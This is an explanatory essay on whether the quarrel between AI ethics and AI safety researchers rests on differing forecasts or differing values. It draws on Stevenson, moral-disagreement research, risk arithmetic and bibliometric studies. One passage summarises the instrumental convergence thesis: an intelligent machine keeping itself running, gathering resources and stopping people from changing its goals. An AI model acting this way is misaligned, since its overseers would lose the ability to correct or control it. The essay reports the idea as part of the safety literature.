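# Is the divide between AI ethics and AI safety about facts or about values?

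## Who are the two communities, and how can a factual disagreement be told from a moral one?

Two communities of researchers and advocates work on the damage that artificial intelligence does or might do, and they have been on bad terms for years. The AI ethics community works mainly on the harms of AI systems in use, such as bias, poor labour conditions, surveillance and a lack of accountability. The AI safety community works mainly on catastrophes that very capable AI might cause, either because humans lose control of it or because somebody misuses it. The worst of these would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

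One explanation of the divide is that the two communities make different forecasts. Safety researchers tend to expect very powerful AI fairly soon and to think it may go badly, while ethics researchers tend to doubt both. This explanation implies the convergence claim, which is that the divide would largely end if the two communities agreed on timelines (estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability) and on the probability of catastrophe. The persistence claim is that the divide would largely survive such agreement. Choosing between the two claims takes some history and some philosophy, because people in a quarrel are not always good judges of what it is about.

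### The communities and their falling-out

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace the ethics community to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the social study of how science and technology are made. Its best-known venue is the academic conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT), and outsiders sometimes call the whole community FAccT. The safety community grew out of the mid-twentieth-century problem of how to control a machine that pursues a goal. Many of its members came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. They publish at machine-learning conferences too, but a good deal of their debate takes place on web forums such as LessWrong.

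The two communities also have different funders. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), in an opinion passage, names Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz among the rich technologists who had paid for safety work. Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. The Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million more in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Ethics researchers have relied more on universities and older charities. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, for example, helped to start the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. Both communities also have members who work for AI companies.

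In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led an AI ethics team at Google, wrote a paper with the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington and several others. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" examined language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. It argued that these models use a great deal of energy, absorb the prejudices of the web pages they learn from, and produce fluent sentences in which readers see meaning that is not there. Google's managers wanted the paper withdrawn or the names of Google employees removed from it. Gebru left in December 2020. She says she was fired, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell the following February, citing breaches of its code of conduct.

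The AI safety community had little to do with any of this, but many ethics researchers drew a lesson about how AI companies treat their critics. Bristow and colleagues record the grievance that grew out of such cases, which is that companies penalised people for raising present harms, and some of the same companies now invest in the safety community's concerns, or at least profess to care about them.

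The open break came in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and declared that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its support, which displeased the researchers who wrote that paper.

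Four of them answered within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that distinguish synthetic media from real ones, and with its point about unelected tech leaders. But they dismissed the core of the letter as "fearmongering and AI hype" and objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, data theft and the concentration of power. They blamed the omission on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, describing the neglect of "active harms right now" as "a privilege that some of us don't have". The two groups wanted several of the same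 things, but this did not reconcile them.

Two months later, a one-sentence statement declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). The heads of the leading companies had not signed the March letter. Their support for this statement made matters worse for critics such as Gebru, who objected that the warning came from people who had themselves put billions into the companies concerned. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety hosted the statement, responded to the worry about neglect by saying that bias and misinformation were urgent risks too, and that societies could manage several risks at once.

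### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues argue in their essay that dividing people into two opposing camps creates a false binary. They point out that even the names mislead, since longtermism is itself a position in ethics, and someone the police arrest because of a faulty face match has every reason to see that as a safety problem. The communities overlap and disagree internally, and plenty of people fit in neither, including accelerationists who want AI built faster, security professionals, open-source developers, and people in poorer countries who mostly want access. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, whom the essay cites, argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI poses doomsday risks and that this is no reason to stop talking about present harms. Many people hold some combination of these views. Journalists have also come to see more than two sides, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is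 confusing*, described a range of competing voices and ideologies.

The divide can be real even though many people belong to both communities. Bristow and colleagues write that "arguably one of the root differences" is how likely each community thinks it is that AI will get out of control. Safety people generally think that developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics people think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This difference leads to later arguments about urgency, money, proportionate regulation and even good faith. Bristow and colleagues also claim that the two communities differ in their values, independently of the probabilities they assign. In their view, safety research expresses mainly utilitarian values, which count everyone's interests equally and include future generations, while ethics research expresses prioritarian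 or egalitarian values, which put the worst off first or aim at equality.

That diagnosis contains part of the convergence claim and part of the persistence claim. It also depends heavily on the word "independently", but Bristow and colleagues don't measure independence. They infer people's values from their research agendas, which also reflect what those people expect to happen. Whatever their moral theory, someone who rules out extinction by AI will very likely spend their career on the people AI hurts now. Testing for a separate difference in values requires comparing people who have the same expectations.

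### Stevenson's distinction

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) provided the standard way to tell a factual disagreement from a moral one in his book *Ethics and Language* (1944) and a short essay, "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement" (1948). Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and at least one of them will not let the matter rest. They disagree in attitude when they want or favour things that they cannot both have and at least one of them wants to change the other's attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* repeats an example in which John's mother thinks football is dangerous and does not want him to play. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway, so they disagree in attitude and looking up the facts would not settle it.

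Most real disputes mix factual and moral disagreement. In Stevenson's main example, a union wants higher wages and a company does not. They may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen, how badly the workers are faring and what the company can afford. Stevenson held that if they came to agree on all these points but still had opposed aims, the ethical issue would remain unresolved. The issue would be over, however, if they agreed on the wage while still disputing the cost of living, because neither side would think that settling the remaining factual questions would change its mind.

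An ethics researcher and a safety researcher may each want a law that makes companies disclose their training data, one because of bias and the other because of catastrophic misuse. They agree about the law even though their forecasts still differ, so a joint letter is limited evidence of what its signers believe. Stevenson also noticed that disagreement *about* attitudes is a kind of disagreement in belief. The accusation that safety researchers do not care about people who are suffering now is a moral reproach, but it is also a factual claim about what those researchers care about, and it may be false.

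Stevenson went further and held that moral judgements consist at least partly of attitudes, but one can use the distinction without accepting that theory. A philosopher who thinks moral judgements are beliefs about moral truths can draw much the same line between moral and non-moral beliefs. In what follows, an empirical disagreement is about what is or will be the case, and evidence could in principle settle it. A normative disagreement is about what matters, what people owe to whom, or who has the right to decide.

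### Would the dispute survive agreement on the facts?

The test in the wage dispute is whether the parties would still be at odds if they agreed on every relevant non-moral fact. Moral philosophers took up this test because of an old argument about whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, one might expect well-informed people to converge on them. The philosopher Richard Boyd thought they mostly would, and wrote in 1988 that "agreement on nonmoral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement" about ordinary moral questions. Collier (2013), in *The Humean Approach to Moral Diversity*, calls a disagreement "ultimate" if it persists through complete consensus on the non-moral facts. Some philosophers are stricter, and count a disagreement as radical only if it would survive in ideal circumstances, with bias and bad reasoning removed as well.

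Richard Brandt tried to run the test in the 1940s, when he interviewed Hopi people in the American Southwest about their moral views and, unlike most anthropologists, also asked why they held them. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few lived long. One informant said that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or that they would be rewarded in an afterlife. The Hopi did not hold the first belief, and he found no sign of the second. He concluded that Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

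Critics have challenged this conclusion. Collier points out that by Brandt's own account Hopi adults often scolded the children for it, and, following the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, that Americans who tolerate factory farms cannot serve as the contrasting case. Moody-Adams also objects more generally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* explains, that practices take their meaning from the culture around them, so an outsider can never be sure that the two groups are judging the same thing.

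John Doris and Alexandra Plakias made a second attempt in 2008, with better data. They used research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on the "culture of honor" among white Southerners in the United States, which calls for a response to insults. In one experiment, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers around the country letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. In some letters he had killed a man who taunted him in public about sleeping with his fiancée, and in others he had stolen cars. Among the 112 replies, Southern employers were markedly more sympathetic to the killer than Northern employers were, but the two groups responded similarly to the car thief. In another experiment, a stranger bumped into male students in a corridor and called them an obscene name. Cortisol, a stress hormone, then rose by about 85 per cent in the Southerners and about 35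 per cent in the Northerners.

Doris and Plakias then worked by elimination through what they call "defusing explanations", which explain a moral disagreement without supposing that it is fundamental. The two groups don't seem to differ over the facts, since presumably both agree that the name is an insult. Nor do the Southerners seem to be merely favouring themselves, since they appear willing to extend the same licence to others. Nobody has independent evidence that they are irrational. On this reasoning, the remaining explanation is a difference in attitude.

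Collier replies that the elimination stopped too soon. Nisbett and Cohen talked to their participants afterwards and found that Southerners saw an insult as concerning their own reputation, while Northerners thought it reflected on the person who delivered it. Southerners also differed in their beliefs about consequences, since they were more likely to believe that a man who fails to respond will lose standing and that norms of honour keep a society orderly. Robson (2022) defends convergence against another of Doris and Plakias's cases, in which a magistrate faces a mob, by arguing that partiality explains why the verdicts differ.

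Collier seems right that there were factual differences to find. But those differences may not produce the moral difference, since people can adopt beliefs that suit what they already approve of. Doris and colleagues call their own conclusion tentative. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) says that confident estimates of how much moral disagreement would survive ideal conditions may be premature, partly because philosophers have not settled what counts as a shortcoming in the people who disagree.

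The test is therefore harder to apply than to state. Concluding that a disagreement is about values only means that nobody has yet thought of a factual explanation for it, and an opponent can always suggest one. But that suggestion is also speculation, so neither explanation should be accepted by default.

### Five kinds of disagreement

A further problem in the case of AI is that the convergence claim covers only agreement on timelines and the probability of catastrophe, which are a small part of the non-moral facts. Suppose two people both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at ten per cent by 2050, but one wants governments to license the largest AI developers and the other opposes it. They may still disagree about facts rather than values. The second person may expect the companies to write the licensing rules themselves and use them to shut out competitors, a process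 known as regulatory capture. Whether that would happen is a factual question, though not one about what AI will be able to do.

A simple division into facts and values is therefore too coarse, and it helps to sort the possible disagreements into five kinds.

| Kind | What people disagree about | An example | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts about AI | When AI will reach some capability, and how likely a catastrophe is | Will developers build systems that nobody can control by 2040? | Events, and before then better evidence about trends |
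| Other facts | How companies, governments and researchers behave, and what AI systems do now | Do executives warn of extinction in order to avoid rules on present products? | Documents, investigations, the record of what companies lobby for |
| Epistemic standards | What counts as evidence, and how much is enough | Can a theoretical argument justify action before anyone has observed the harm? | Argument about method, and the track record of each method |
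| Concepts | What a word covers | Is biased policing a problem of AI safety? | A choice about how to use the word |
| Values | What matters, what people owe to whom, who has the right to decide | How should the interests of future people weigh against those of people whom AI harms now? | Moral argument, or failing that a compromise |

One short document can contain all five. Gebru and colleagues make a forecast, or at least reject one, when they call powerful digital minds "imaginary". Their remark that academics enjoying an "AI summer" are "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley" is a claim about other facts. They take a position on evidence when they contrast "hypothetical" risks with "actual harms". Their complaint that talk of digital minds "misattributes agency" depends partly on what makes something an agent. And they want immigrants, artists, gig workers and the people who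 filter the outputs of AI systems to have a say in decisions about the technology, which is a view about who has the right to decide. If they adopted the Future of Life Institute's timelines, only the forecast would have to change immediately.

Disagreements about epistemic standards and concepts are hard to classify because they involve both facts and values. How much evidence is enough to act on, for example, depends partly on how bad it would be to act wrongly and how bad it would be to wait. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk.

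A different difficulty arises when the two communities use the same word for different concepts. According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers use "existential risk" for the extinction of humanity, while ethics researchers use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. Two people could therefore agree on everything that a predictive policing system does to a neighbourhood and still dispute whether it poses an existential risk. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* that people can genuinely disagree even when they mean different things by a word, because they may be negotiating over how everyone ought to use it. This negotiation matters for a word like "safety" because governments and donors attach institutes and budgets to it.

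Two people can differ in values even when they care about the same things. Collier thinks that nearly all known moral disagreements dissolve on inspection, but makes an exception for cases in which values that everybody shares conflict. David Hume's example was the free mixing of men and women. The ancient Greeks and the modern French could both find it pleasant and both expect it to cause scandals, yet they judged it differently. Likewise, an ethics researcher and a safety researcher could both care about people not yet born and about the badly paid worker who labels data in Nairobi, but rank the two differently when there is only one grant to give.

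The persistence claim could therefore be true for reasons that have little to do with morality. If the communities shared their forecasts but still disagreed because ethics researchers distrust AI companies and safety researchers trust them more, the divide would persist, but it would be about facts.

### What "at root" could mean

People who say that the quarrel is "at root" about one thing or another can mean at least three things. They may mean what started it, a historical question whose answer would include the different academic origins of the two communities, the Google firings and the letters of 2023. They may mean what sustains it, and possible causes include competition for money and attention, and lingering resentment over insults. Or they may mean what would remain of it if everyone shared the same forecasts about AI.

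A disagreement can start for one reason and continue for another, and neither reason is enough to show whether it would remain once the facts were settled. Suppose two neighbours fall out over a factual question, where the boundary between their gardens runs. Ten years later a surveyor settles it, but they still do not speak because of what each said about the other in the meantime. A factual mistake started the quarrel and resentment kept it going. Whether they still disagree about anything depends on whether either of them cares about more than the strip of land. Similarly, evidence that the Google firings embittered ethics researchers, or that the two communities compete for the same donors, does not by itself show that a shared forecast would fail to reconcile them.

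The dispute between the convergence claim and the persistence claim is about how much of the divide would remain if both communities held the same forecast. Nobody can test this directly, because there is no way to give two communities the same forecast. Approximate evidence comes from people with opposed views of the risk who met to look for the crux, the question whose answer would change their minds; from people whose timelines shortened as AI advanced; and from statements that members of both communities signed. All three kinds of evidence need careful interpretation. People who volunteer for such conversations, or who change their forecasts in public, are probably not typical of their communities.

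## Why might agreement on timelines and risk bring the two communities together?

Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, finds it odd that the two communities are enemies when both want AI to benefit people. He says that a core issue between them is whether existential risk from AI is real. If it isn't, there is a strong case for moving money and attention to harms that are. If it is, somebody has to work on it, and telling those people to be quiet is a mistake. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, puts himself mostly on the safety side, but an ethics researcher could accept both conditional statements without giving anything up. The two communities would then agree about what to do in either case and disagree only about whether the risk is real.

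### Is the danger a ghost story?

Häggström cites Meredith Whittaker as someone who thinks the risk is not real. Whittaker is the president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In 2023 Whittaker called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023) also quotes Whittaker as saying that there was "no more evidence now than there was in 1950" for such risks.

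These are factual claims. Whittaker did not reject the safety community's priorities on the moral ground that the people AI already hurts should come first even if the danger is real. If her remarks are typical of the ethics community, better evidence of danger should change minds there.

fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) also quotes the second half of Whittaker's "ghost story" sentence, which says the story "is being used to hijack attention" from the problem that regulation needs to solve. This criticism is about how people use the fear, and it could be true even if the fear is justified, since people can also use a real danger to divert attention. If Whittaker came to believe in the danger, she would drop her complaint about the evidence but might still object to the hijacking.

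Häggström breaks the question of whether the risk is real into three claims. The first is that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. The second is that people could build one in the not-too-distant future. The third is that, unless they take great care over its goals, the machine may acquire and pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. He supports the third claim with two ideas from the safety literature. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any ultimate goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so high intelligence does not guarantee benevolent goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any ultimate goal gives a sufficiently intelligent machine reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and stop people from changing its goals.

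One can doubt all of this. The philosophers Müller and Cannon, for instance, argued in 2021 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that it is wrong to kill people to make more paperclips. Häggström replies that it might understand what humans call wrong without sharing the value. But both sides of this exchange care equally about human extinction, as one would expect if the convergence claim is right.

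Häggström's explanation of why ethics researchers dismiss the risk gives less support to the convergence claim. He speculates, as he admits, that many of them see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups. A danger that would kill everybody equally makes little sense in those terms, so they may accept weak evidence against it. If he is right, a difference in moral and political outlook sustains the difference in forecasts, and may continue to do so when new evidence arrives. The same suspicion applies to his own side, since people who are good at mathematics may like to believe that the world's most important problem is a mathematical one.

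### Static and changing pictures of AI

Safety people on web forums have offered another explanation of why the forecasts differ. They say ethics researchers assume that AI will stay about as good as it is now for some time, so it makes sense to study what companies, employers and police forces do with it. Safety researchers expect AI to change fast, and see today's systems as a brief stage on the way to something much more powerful and dangerous. People with these different expectations can draw opposite conclusions from the same new model about what to work on.

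This explanation applies to both communities, since each would take up the other's concerns if its own picture of AI proved wrong. If it became undeniable that uncontrollable machines were about to arrive, ethics researchers would presumably worry about them as much as anybody. If deep learning, the technique behind current AI, turned out to have reached a permanent limit, safety researchers would have much less to fear and good reason to turn to the harms of existing systems.

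But these cases are extreme. Nearly everybody would drop nearly everything to prevent a catastrophe that was certain to happen next month. Two people who would both do so might still respond differently to a 5 per cent chance over ten years, which is closer to what the communities argue about. "Static" is also unfair to some ethics researchers. A person can expect AI to improve very quickly and think that the main results will be better surveillance and richer companies.

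Limited survey evidence suggests that people with different forecasts share a sense of duty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 77 per cent of the AI experts who responded agreed that "technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks". Agreement was high among safety researchers, academics and people in industry, although experts differ widely on how large the risk is. This suggests that much of their disagreement is about the risk itself. However, Field's groups don't correspond to the two communities, and respondents could agree that somebody should be concerned without committing themselves to anything.

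*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) offers a rival reading, in which the communities differ over risk, evidence and moral priority all at once. Safety researchers treat aligning AI with human values as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. This reading may well be true, but these framings could also follow from different forecasts, as could the research agendas from which Bristow and colleagues inferred people's values.

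### Counting only the people alive now

Gebru and colleagues blamed longtermism for what the pause letter left out. If worry about AI catastrophe depended on longtermism, the divide would be partly about values, because people can agree on a forecast and still disagree about how much to care about people who do not exist yet. The case that agreement on timelines and risk could bring the two communities together is therefore much stronger if the worry makes sense without longtermism, as it does on short timelines.

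About 8.2 billion people are alive. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that AI kills all of them within ten years. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die:

0.05 × 8.2 billion = 410 million.

This calculation gives no weight to future generations. The figure of 410 million deaths is a way to compare risks, not a prediction, because in this example AI kills either everybody or nobody. A more careful version would leave out people who would have died of something else first, but over ten years that correction is small.

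Almost nobody alive today will be alive in a hundred years, so if the same 5 per cent chance were that far off, the expected deaths among people now living would be close to zero. Anyone who called the risk urgent would have to appeal to the interests of people not yet born, which is unnecessary if timelines are short.

Timelines did shorten. Häggström notes that the most ambitious forecast of 2020 had a median date about three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. He therefore wants people to stop calling AI catastrophe a "long-term" issue. He still thinks the longtermist argument is valid, but finds it a needlessly roundabout way of telling people that AI may kill them and their families within years. He thinks using it less might help to reconcile the two communities. The blogger Scott Alexander had already made much the same recommendation in *"Long-Termism"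 vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He argued that talking about existential risk directly does not require listeners to accept "controversial philosophical assumptions", and that it directs objections to the question that most needs an answer, whether there is really a high chance that we are all going to die soon.

Short timelines also weaken the contrast that Bristow and colleagues drew between safety researchers who count everybody's interests equally and ethics researchers who put the worst off first. If there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction, a data labeller in Nairobi faces that chance of death along with everyone else. Even for someone who cared only about the poorest billion people, that would mean 50 million expected deaths.

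Governments could reach a similar conclusion with the cost-benefit analysis they already use. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley take published estimates of the risk over the next century from AI (10 per cent), engineered pandemics (3 per cent) and nuclear war (5 per cent). From these they estimate that the average American alive today has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, about ten times their chance of dying in a car accident. They conclude that governments should do much more to reduce these risks even if future generations do not matter at all.

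In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) makes a similar calculation for AI alone. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP every year to reduce it.

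The strongest argument for convergence is that an ethics researcher who came to accept the safety community's forecasts about timelines and risk would not need a new moral theory to share that community's fears.

### What an agreed forecast leaves open

How much to spend on a risk depends on both its size and its tractability, meaning how far a given effort would lower its probability. If nothing could be done about a 5 per cent chance of extinction, there would be no reason to spend money on it.

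Suppose a foundation has one grant to give. An ethics group would use it to find and correct a faulty hospital algorithm that sends sick patients home, which everybody agrees would save 100 lives. A safety group would use it for research on controlling advanced AI. To save as many lives in expectation, the safety project must lower the probability of extinction by 100 divided by the world's population of 8.2 billion, or about 1.2 in 100 million.

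That sounds like a very low bar, and it is the same bar whatever the risk is. What changes with the forecast is the share of the risk that the project has to remove:

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Expected deaths | Share of the risk a project must remove to equal 100 lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 410 million | 1 part in 4.1 million |
| 1% | 82 million | 1 part in 820,000 |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 1 part in 82,000 |
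| 0.001% | 82,000 | 1 part in 820 |

The forecast matters because someone who puts the risk at 0.001 per cent needs the safety group to solve a noticeable fraction of the whole problem, while someone who puts it at 5 per cent needs only a tiny contribution. But two people who agree on 5 per cent can still disagree about whether this particular project makes even a tiny contribution. One may think that it lowers the probability by 1 in 10 million, which would save 820 lives in expectation. The other may think that it achieves nothing, or that companies will use the results to release dangerous systems sooner, which would increase expected deaths. No experiment could show which of them is right, because nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of something that can happen only once.

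Even people inside effective altruism disagree about this. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, by the forecaster Eli Lifland (2022), starts from an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1 per cent. Lifland assumed that the spending would last 30 years and cut a 10 per cent risk to 9.9 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, that is $3 billion for 8 million expected lives, or $375 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that global health work, such as handing out malaria bednets, saves a life for about $4,500. On these figures, AI safety would save twelve times as many lives per dollar, but the 1 per cent is a guess. If the true figure were below about 0.08 per cent, bednets would save more. Lifland concluded that, for someone who counts only present people, the case for putting existential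 risk first depends on claims about tractability that are far from obvious. In a reply to a reader, Lifland also said it was unclear whether past work on AI risk, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm.

Some of the largest spending figures in this literature assume that the spending will work. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper on existential risk and economic growth, takes its title from the slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe. It finds that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10 per cent of the world's consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1 per cent, but it assumes that this would make a good outcome certain. Jones is more careful, and says that the 5 per cent of GDP could be justified "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". *Mind the Gap!* records that critics also question the tractability of what ethics researchers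 recommend.

Disagreement about tractability counts against the convergence claim, but it is still about facts.

Values could still affect which side people take. Will MacAskill, the philosopher who did most to popularise longtermism, warned in a reply to Alexander that people who worried about AI only for the sake of the living might come to want to speed it up, if they decided that the danger was small compared with how much the living stood to gain from AI that went well.

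*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), shows how launching superintelligence could raise life expectancy even if the danger were large. In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has 40 more years of life without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it arrives safely and medicine can then keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If safety research might make a later launch less dangerous, some delay is often better, though usually less than ten years. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier. Bostrom presents this as one perspective, which counts only existing people, and leaves the interests of future generations for another paper.

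Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's analysis. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out consent and future generations, whom he cares about, and treats people as if they wanted little besides their own well-being. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody takes such a gamble. Both men regard extinction by AI as a serious possibility, but they still disagree about what people alive today may risk and who has the right to decide. In 2024, Häggström had recommended that safety advocates talk less about future generations when trying to win over ethics researchers. Two years later, he appealed to future generations himself when arguing with Bostrom, who is on his own side of the divide.

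Leaving out future people also changes which catastrophes count. The post *X-risk mitigation does actually require longtermism* points out that the deaths of 8 billion people are very bad on anyone's view, but extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. If civilisation collapsed permanently but most people survived, much of the loss would fall on later generations, and a count of present deaths would miss it.

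The calculation also matters only to people who are willing to compare harms by expected deaths. Someone who thinks that a wrongful arrest is an injustice to a particular person, which no reduction in risk elsewhere can cancel, will not accept 410 million expected deaths as the figure to measure it against. That person may still be afraid of dying. People don't need a theory of expected value to want to stop something that has a 5 per cent chance of killing their children, and Alexander makes roughly this point in reply to Lifland. But ordinary fear supports only the conclusion that somebody should deal with the danger, which doesn't settle whether the safety group or the hospital project should get the grant.

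### What the convergence claim predicts

If the convergence claim is true, several things should follow.

- Ethics researchers whose timelines shorten, or who come to think catastrophe more likely, should start to treat loss of control as a priority, and should do so without first changing their moral views. Safety researchers whose timelines lengthen should move towards present harms.
- Among people who make the same forecast, knowing which community somebody belongs to should tell one little about which laws and research they favour.
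- When people from opposite sides look for the crux of their disagreement, they should find it in what they expect AI to be able to do and how likely they think it is to go wrong.
- People who already agree that the risk is high should mostly agree about what to do. Bostrom and Häggström are an awkward case here, although neither belongs to the ethics community.

Friendliness is a poor test of the claim, since resentment can outlast agreement. The best evidence against it would be ethics researchers who greatly revised their forecasts but kept the same priorities. The remaining disagreement would be about facts if they doubted that safety projects work, and about values if they believed that the people AI is hurting now should be helped first, whatever the odds of extinction.

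## How much of the quarrel is about attention and money?

AI ethics and AI safety researchers hardly ever argue with each other in print about whether a catastrophe is coming, though one would expect them to if that were their main disagreement. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted 3,555 research papers from the two fields by how each paper deals with the other field, and found 32 that openly confront it.

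### Two literatures that seldom meet

The ethics half of the collection has 1,775 papers, including everything from FAccT and AIES, the two main conferences on AI ethics, since both began in 2018. Safety research has no such conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built the other half from an earlier collection of published papers and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Each paper has two scores from 1 to 4, one for engagement (how directly it deals with the other field's positions) and one for integration (how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework). Treating scores of 3 and 4 as high and the rest as low sorts the 3,536 papers with a full text online into four modes.

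| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: both sets of concerns appear side by side | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging: the paper faces the disagreements and looks for joint work | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation: the paper rejects the other field's framing | High | Low | 32 |

Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Confrontational papers made up 1.48 per cent of ethics papers and 0.34 per cent of safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give two examples of objections in the ethics papers, only the first of which is about what AI can do. The first is that people who worry about loss of control presume AI systems that work better than real ones often do. The second is that a focus on future existential threats obscures the harm that present systems already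 cause.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal, but their scores cannot show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper on whether a credit-scoring program treats men and women alike has no reason to discuss rogue superintelligence, so it will score 1 for engagement simply because it keeps to its subject.

OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna scored the papers. To check its scores, the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes and 100 that it had classified as disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's explanations wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores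 when the explanations convinced them. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the increase partly reflects how persuasive the explanations were.

The sample of 100 is also small. If one in every hundred papers that the model classified as disengaged were actually confrontational, there would be about 34 more confrontational papers, which would double the total. A random sample of 100 would have more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them. Even with the total doubled, confrontational papers would make up less than 2 per cent of the literature.

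In a second count, another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded the stance each of the 163 papers in the rarer modes took on every risk or remedy it discussed. Of 1,254 stances, 71 per cent were endorsements, 26 per cent were endorsements with conditions, and only 17 (1.36 per cent) contested a risk or remedy. Nobody checked these codings independently. They also don't show that the fields agree, because an ethics paper that attacks the safety community while endorsing four worries about bias adds four endorsements to the total. Still, 17 is few given that 32 papers were openly confrontational, which suggests that these papers seldom deny a particular danger and mostly object to how much weight people give it or how they describe it.

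Research papers are a poor place to look for a quarrel because reviewers discourage insults. Whittaker, for example, made her remark about a ghost story to the press. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they may miss what people write on social media and forums such as LessWrong. They add that funding and lobbying, which they did not study, may be the main causes of confrontation.

Safety and ethics researchers also tend to write papers with people in their own field. In *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Of all the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent are connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. If the labels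 were assigned at random across the same network, the figure would be 21.5 per cent.

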